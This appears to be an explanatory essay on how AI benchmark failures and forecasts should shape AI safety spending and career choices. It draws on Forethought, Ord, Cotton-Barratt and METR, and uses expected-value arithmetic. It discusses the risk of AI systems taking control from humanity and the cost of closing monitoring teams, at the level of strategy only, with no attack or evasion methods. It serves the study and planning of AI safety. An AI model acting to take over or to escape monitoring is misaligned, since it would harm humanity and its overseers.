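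Automated AI research shows how quickly a finding that AI lacks a capability can become outdated. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model was speeding up research in line with current trends. In November, the company said it had met its threshold for automated research, although Mythos 5.2 did not meet it alone. Anyone who had taken the September finding to mean that the threshold was several years away would have had to revise that view within about ten weeks.

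### What the remaining hard tests can rule out

Epoch AI argues that designers can no longer make a hard benchmark from text-only questions that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours. A test that models still fail now has to drop at least one of those features, for instance by using images, taking much longer, or requiring something that no human can do. The table covers four kinds of test that remain hard. In one of them, TASTE, models choose between proposals for AI safety research.

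| Test | Main risk it bears on | What continued failure would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Rapid replacement of workers | Much freelance work still needs people | Cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research |
| TASTE | Automated AI research, especially on safety | Models can't choose safety projects unaided | Faster research with people choosing |
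| Open mathematical problems | AI research that needs very original ideas | Models lack some abilities that experts lack too | Any harm that needs only expert skill |
| Real research tasks at AI companies | Automated AI research | Research without people is some way off | Partial automation, cyberattacks, weapons |

The Remote Labor Index does well on breadth and on tools, which its testers took great care over. The gap is less reassuring, because Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is 2.5 units short of 90% on the logistic scale used earlier, and the best score has been rising by about 0.27 units a month. If that continued, models would reach 90% in nine or ten months. A long stall would be good evidence that companies couldn't soon replace most remote workers, but much weaker evidence about models' ability to do AI research, because a model doesn't need to animate an advertisement or design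 a ring to improve another model. The results for software and data projects alone would be more relevant to that risk.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is closer to the work of AI research. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected by chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

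This failure has persisted across models from several companies and generations, but the test is small. Only 27 points separate guessing from the estimated human level, and each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so the test could miss a substantial improvement. The way the proposals were paired may matter too. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs written for different research questions, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. If that is the main problem, it may be fairly easy to fix.

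AI also doesn't need the judgment that TASTE tests to become dangerous, because people can choose the projects. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This happened while the best models were barely better than chance at judging safety proposals. Continued failure on TASTE could be bad news, because AI would be speeding up the development of more capable systems while people still had to decide how to make them safe.

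Open mathematical problems are often much harder than causing harm. Someone can write an exploit or sabotage a training run without solving a problem that no mathematician has solved, so failing on open problems is like failing test C, the invented test that many dangerous systems would fail. AI systems are also solving some open problems. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two in black hole physics during testing. As the easier problems are solved, the remaining ones will tend to be harder, and sceptics will always have some to cite. If models stopped solving new ones for several generations, that would suggest a limit on originality, which might slow AI research that depended on new ideas. It would be only weak evidence about cyberattacks that use known methods.

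### Failures at real AI research

The sceptics' best current evidence comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much its coding agents speed up research and where they remain weak. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents, without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A fully automated AI company would have to do these tasks, and most are much easier than running the whole company. The people using the agents also had every reason to give them good tools.

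Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such results undermine forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He calculates that if the standard is 80% success instead of 50%, projections from benchmark scores give horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about a year and a half behind the projections. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If he is right about the trend, the delay could be considerably longer.

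This is a serious argument against expecting AI research to run without people very soon. But four months is a short time in which to establish a trend, and partial automation can matter well before the agents can work alone. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

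METR has tried to measure judgement directly by asking models to design evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to the same article, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they cover different models or standards. Either way, the rating has risen quickly for an ability that sceptics might reasonably have expected to improve slowly.

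Failures on this kind of work are becoming more relevant but harder to interpret. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Comparing models with people is expensive on longer tasks, and open-ended tasks need human judges, who often disagree. METR's tests also cover public models, so they can miss the abilities of unreleased systems.

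If OpenAI's agents still completed only about half of the same two-to-four-hour tasks after several more generations of models, that would be strong evidence against fully automated AI research within a few years. The tasks would have to stay the same because staff who trust their agents more may give them harder assignments, which could keep the success rate near 46% even as the agents improve.

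## When should longer timelines change safety priorities?

Longer timelines should change safety priorities when early danger becomes so unlikely that slower work does more good on balance, even though urgent work would achieve more if the danger did come early. A low benchmark score seldom lengthens a forecast that much.

The expected value of an effort on a given timeline is the probability of that timeline multiplied by how much good the effort would do if that timeline turned out to be the real one, which Forethought calls leverage. If urgent work has three times as much leverage on short timelines as slow work has on long ones, the next dollar should go to urgent work whenever short timelines are more than 25% likely, because at 25% the two expected values are equal (25% × 3 = 75% × 1).

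### How leverage varies with the kind of work

In January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote a rough research note for Forethought on how people's leverage to improve the long-term future changes with AI timelines. They considered both reducing the chance that AI systems take control from humanity and making the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

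| Effort | Timelines with the most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work against AI takeover | 2–10 years, towards the short end | The risk is higher and few people are ready to reduce it |
| Funding for work against AI takeover | 2–10 years, towards the long end | Large sums take time to spend well |
| Improving a future without takeover | More than 10 years | Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover |

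On short timelines, skilled people would be scarcer than money. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time available, because new projects need staff and new researchers need training. On longer timelines, funders could expand gradually, and might also be able to pay for AI systems that do research at a human level under human control. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow to two to six times their size.

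If a low benchmark score moved probability in a timeline forecast from 2027 to 2035, a donor's money would therefore do more good than the donor had expected, while an experienced researcher would have less reason to work on today's systems immediately.

MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than if it does in 2027. Each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that enough powerful people have good values, and that society avoids serious mistakes in developing and combining those values. Taylor's result rises from 0.21 for 2027 to 0.27 for 2035 (a ratio of 1.29), and MacAskill's rises from 0.044 to 0.068 (1.54).

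Preventing a takeover in 2035 would then save a more valuable future. Someone who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point on a 2035 timeline would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on a 2027 timeline to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly do this, but doubt that funders could.

Most of the 30–50% comes from the two probabilities about values, which are the hardest to estimate. With just the other two, 2035 would be only 4–6% better than 2027. Taylor calls several of her figures "illegible guesses", and the pair warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put short timelines ahead. The difference between people and money is a better guide to action, because it depends on how quickly organisations can hire and train.

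### When the important decisions will come

A post on the blog Multiplier proposes that forecasters ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of those decisions may come years before a milestone such as automated AI research, and others years after it.

The post takes its estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He gives roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but he expects only 15% of the important decision-making to happen before 2029. The post then multiplies each period's share by a guess at its leverage:

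| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The years before 2029 have the smallest share of important decisions but the largest share of the weight.

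The arithmetic is right, but the leverage figures are weakly supported. They come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says they may be "totally wrong". With multipliers of 2x and 1/2x instead of 3x and 1/3x, the share for the years before 2029 would be 32%.

The post applies the method to a student deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40% more effective each year until 2036, after which it would make no difference. Before the adjustment for leverage, starting work at once is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while studying first is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. After the adjustment, starting work is worth 87 and studying first 61, so the student should skip the degree. The same advice holds for any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029, not only for one as high as 3.

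A low benchmark score could reverse the advice, but only if it were informative enough to lower the estimated share of important decisions made before 2029 from 15% to about 6%. If we treat that share as a probability, failing a test that nearly every dangerous system would pass, such as the invented test A, would lower it to 5.6%. Failing test C, which many dangerous systems would also fail, would lower it only to 13%, and the student should still skip the degree.

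### How far a budget should move

A funder can divide money between timelines instead of choosing one. A simple rule is to give each timeline a share in proportion to its probability times its leverage. If urgent work has three times the leverage and short timelines have probability p, its share is

share for urgent work = 3p / (3p + (1 − p))

At a probability of 30%, urgent work gets 56% of the budget. A failure on test C lowers the probability to 27% and urgent work's share to 53%. A failure on test A is more informative and lowers the probability to 12.5%, but urgent work still gets 30% of the budget.

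Proportional splitting is a simplification, but it is the best policy if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. With 56% of the budget on urgent work, an extra dollar does equal good on either side (0.9 / 0.5625 = 0.7 / 0.4375 = 1.6), so moving money between them would not help.

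Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why returns might be roughly logarithmic. A research field contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others. If people solve the easy ones first, each further doubling of effort solves about as many problems as the last. The pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field. In one of his models, doubling the effort reduces the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Square-root returns behave in the same way, and they make the best split more extreme:

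| Probability of short timelines | Urgent share, logarithmic returns | Urgent share, square-root returns | Urgent share, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 62% | 100% |
| 27% | 53% | 55% | 100% |
| 12.5% | 30% | 16% | 0% |

Returns to safety work almost certainly diminish, because the best researchers and projects are limited in number. A modest change in a forecast should therefore usually cause a modest change in spending. If returns didn't diminish, the whole budget should go to whichever side had the higher product, and a small change in probability across 25% would move all of it.

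People often give urgent work high leverage partly because few people are doing it, but this counts the same advantage twice when they apply the proportional rule. The rule already accounts for today's shortage because it assumes that the first dollars do the most good. It doesn't account for the work that other people will do later if timelines are long, so this expected work is a legitimate reason to raise the leverage of urgent work.

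Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built this future work into a formula. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

value of work on early AI / value of work on later AI = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The 0.22 is the ratio of the probabilities, which is low because his colleagues thought early AI was much less likely. The 1.5 reflects how much better people can predict what will be useful in the near future. The 10 means that work on later AI would eventually receive ten times the resources, so an extra unit of resources today would add less. Estimates of the last figure ranged from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone would put the answer anywhere from about 0.5 to 10.

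Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work in future and that this growth continues until AI arrives. Under this assumption, work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models and recommended a portfolio of separate efforts. A multiplier of 3 is therefore more reasonable for comparing two pieces of direct research than for comparing research with recruiting people who will recruit others.

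### The cost of each mistake

If an AI company relaxes its safety priorities and danger comes early, it may lack preparation that takes more than a few months to rebuild. A company that closed its monitoring team would have to hire new people and give them time to learn how its systems work and what normal behaviour looks like. Some losses would be permanent. If thieves copied a model's weights while the company was delaying a security upgrade, upgrading later would not recover them.

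Staying urgent when danger is distant does less harm in a single year, but the harm accumulates. Money spent on a rushed project can't pay for a research institute, and a student who skips a degree may spend a decade in less influential jobs. People who expect to have only two years may also compromise their principles to win over whoever currently runs the government or the leading AI company. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord worries about such compromises because different people may be in charge by the time it matters.

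Repeated warnings can also damage credibility. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that nobody will listen when true AGI arrives. He also argues that talk of imminent AGI made governments covet the technology and use unreliable systems in war. Cotton-Barratt raised a milder version of the problem in 2015, arguing that if early AI has a 1% chance and doesn't arrive, people will later think the chance was zero and the work was wasted.

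*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, shows how this can happen even to forecasters who are open about their uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, now gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. In the comments on an essay by Ord that Forethought published, a co-author of the scenario explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that by the time it changed, rewriting the nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Many readers still took the title as a prediction. Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by giving a range of dates, and can do so without cutting back on urgent work.

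When a company can't split a decision, such as whether to close its only monitoring team, the threshold depends on the relative size of the two possible losses. If the loss from wrongly closing the team would be three times the loss from keeping it unnecessarily, the company should keep it as long as early danger is more than 25% likely. If the loss would be ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 9%. A failure on test A puts the forecast at 12.5%, which would justify closing the team in the first case but not the second.

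### The case for slower work

The best argument for giving less priority to urgent work depends on expert disagreement, not on benchmarks. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord argues that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that nobody should be confident in either a short or a long timeline. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific progress, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. In the interview, he points out that models keep going from weak scores to saturation, and that nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten.

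Much of the most valuable work takes years. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, AI governance hardly existed as a field. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their help. Someone who insisted on results within two years would not have started work on either project.

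The risk of being too late reduces the value of such projects less than people might expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If a project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives, it would still be the best choice after losing half its value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

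Urgent work also becomes outdated if timelines are long. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before his essay, and the next nine years could bring equally large changes in technology, politics and the leading companies. By 2035, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have turned voters against AI. A plan that depends on today's models and officials might then be useless, while a trained researcher or a respected institution could adapt.

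One commenter on the essay agreed with many of these points but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave fully automated AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If that milestone is the deadline, a book that takes five years to write has only half its expected value, because there is a 50% chance it will be finished too late. The commenter also expected work focused on short timelines to remain useful if timelines are longer, and thought that in practice work focused on long timelines tended to be less useful if timelines are short.

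This disagreement depends on leverage as well as probability. Suppose direct work is worth 3 if AI arrives within five years and 1 if it arrives later, while the book is worth nothing if AI arrives first. On Ord's odds, direct work is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the book is the better choice only if it does more than 1.75 times as much good as direct work does when AI arrives later. On the commenter's odds, it has to do more than four times as much. A new field or a very successful movement could meet either threshold, but a degree that makes someone 40% more effective would meet neither.

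The case for urgent work is stronger if that work is still useful on long timelines. Suppose a dollar of urgent work achieves half as much on a long timeline as a dollar of slow work. With three times the leverage on short timelines, the next dollar should go to urgent work if short timelines are more than 14% likely. Without any carryover, the threshold would be 25%. Experienced staff and security for model weights should carry over fairly well. Detailed plans for controlling a particular model or persuading a particular administration probably won't.

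Some slow research is useful even if timelines are short. Nesov points out in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could ask capable AI systems to continue an unfinished research agenda. Without human work on the agenda, those systems might concentrate on whatever safety ideas were already well developed. This is a reason to write up slow research early, but doing so helps only if the AI systems are trustworthy enough to do safety work and arrive with enough time left to do it. Handing off research this way also does little for a student halfway through a degree.

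### One person's choice and the whole field's

In the interview, Ord recommends that individuals specialise rather than prepare for every timeline, while the field as a whole makes sure that somebody is working on each plausible one. Two people with the same forecast can therefore be right to do different things. Someone who can improve safety at a leading AI company this year should keep doing it, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up.

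A small funder should support whichever kind of work is underfunded relative to the field's ideal split, rather than copy that split. Suppose urgent work should receive 56% of all effort but already receives 70%. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do 1.8 times as much good in slow work, so a small funder should put everything there. If urgent work received only 40% under the same forecast, the next dollar would do 1.9 times as much good in urgent work, and the funder should put everything there instead.

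Nobody seems to know the current split. Ord suspects the AI safety community has gone beyond hedging against early AI and is betting on it, but admits he can't see the whole portfolio. The post on Multiplier suggests the field may already be close to its adjusted shares. Another commenter on Ord's essay thought people were hedging badly against early AI, because too few were trying to slow AI down and many research projects would help only if AI came late. An estimate of who is working on what might change a funder's decision more than another benchmark result.

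Ord sees a different imbalance outside the field, where governments give far too little weight to AI arriving soon. He compares them to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. A minister who relied on the later date because some experts found it credible would neglect the evacuation plan. So his essay can be a good reason for a specialist charity to do more slow work and for a government to do more urgent work.

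### Which steps a low score can justify

Some ways of relaxing short-timeline priorities are quick to reverse. A funder can give a student programme a one-year grant and reconsider it the next year, or a company can lend two members of its monitoring team to another project. If forecast timelines shorten, the money and people can return within weeks or months. A fairly weak change in the evidence can justify steps like these because a mistake would do little harm.

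Saving money is also reversible, but it protects poorly against early danger. A donor who saves can pay for slow work later, but may find nothing useful to fund if only a few months remain. The case for patient saving assumes that waiting carries little risk. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that "we should probably be spending more now".

Closing a team or delaying a large security project is harder to undo. A company might promise to restart the work once benchmark scores rise, but that is safe only if it can finish the work before the danger arrives. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 took 161 days to rise from almost zero to more than 60%. A company that had promised to restart at 5% would have had less than two months' warning. That might be long enough to reassign existing staff, but probably not to recruit and train a new team.

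Humanity's Last Exam would have given more warning, but nobody can predict how quickly test scores will rise. A company should therefore plan for a fast rise. It should also allow for dangerous abilities that appear before the score rises, as hacking ability did in GPT-5.5. An early signal from a test of the dangerous skill would be a better trigger than a puzzle score.

Some preparation can't go much faster even with more people. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was unsure how early such work has to begin, but examples from business suggested a couple of years at most. A master's degree takes about as long, and Ord's book takes five years. All of these are much longer than the rise on ARC-AGI-3, so anyone who waits for scores to climb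 before starting will be too late if danger follows soon after.

Long lead times are a reason to start slow work early as well as to protect urgent work. In 2014, when surveyed experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040, Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on building the movement and choosing its direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. That decade has passed, and forecasts have shortened so much that what counts as a long timeline has changed. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled in 2025 that a writer in 2016 had needed 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Ord's median is now 2038. Even someone who accepts his longer timeline has about twelve years to complete work that may take five or ten, and still has to prepare for the one in five chance that AI arrives within five years.
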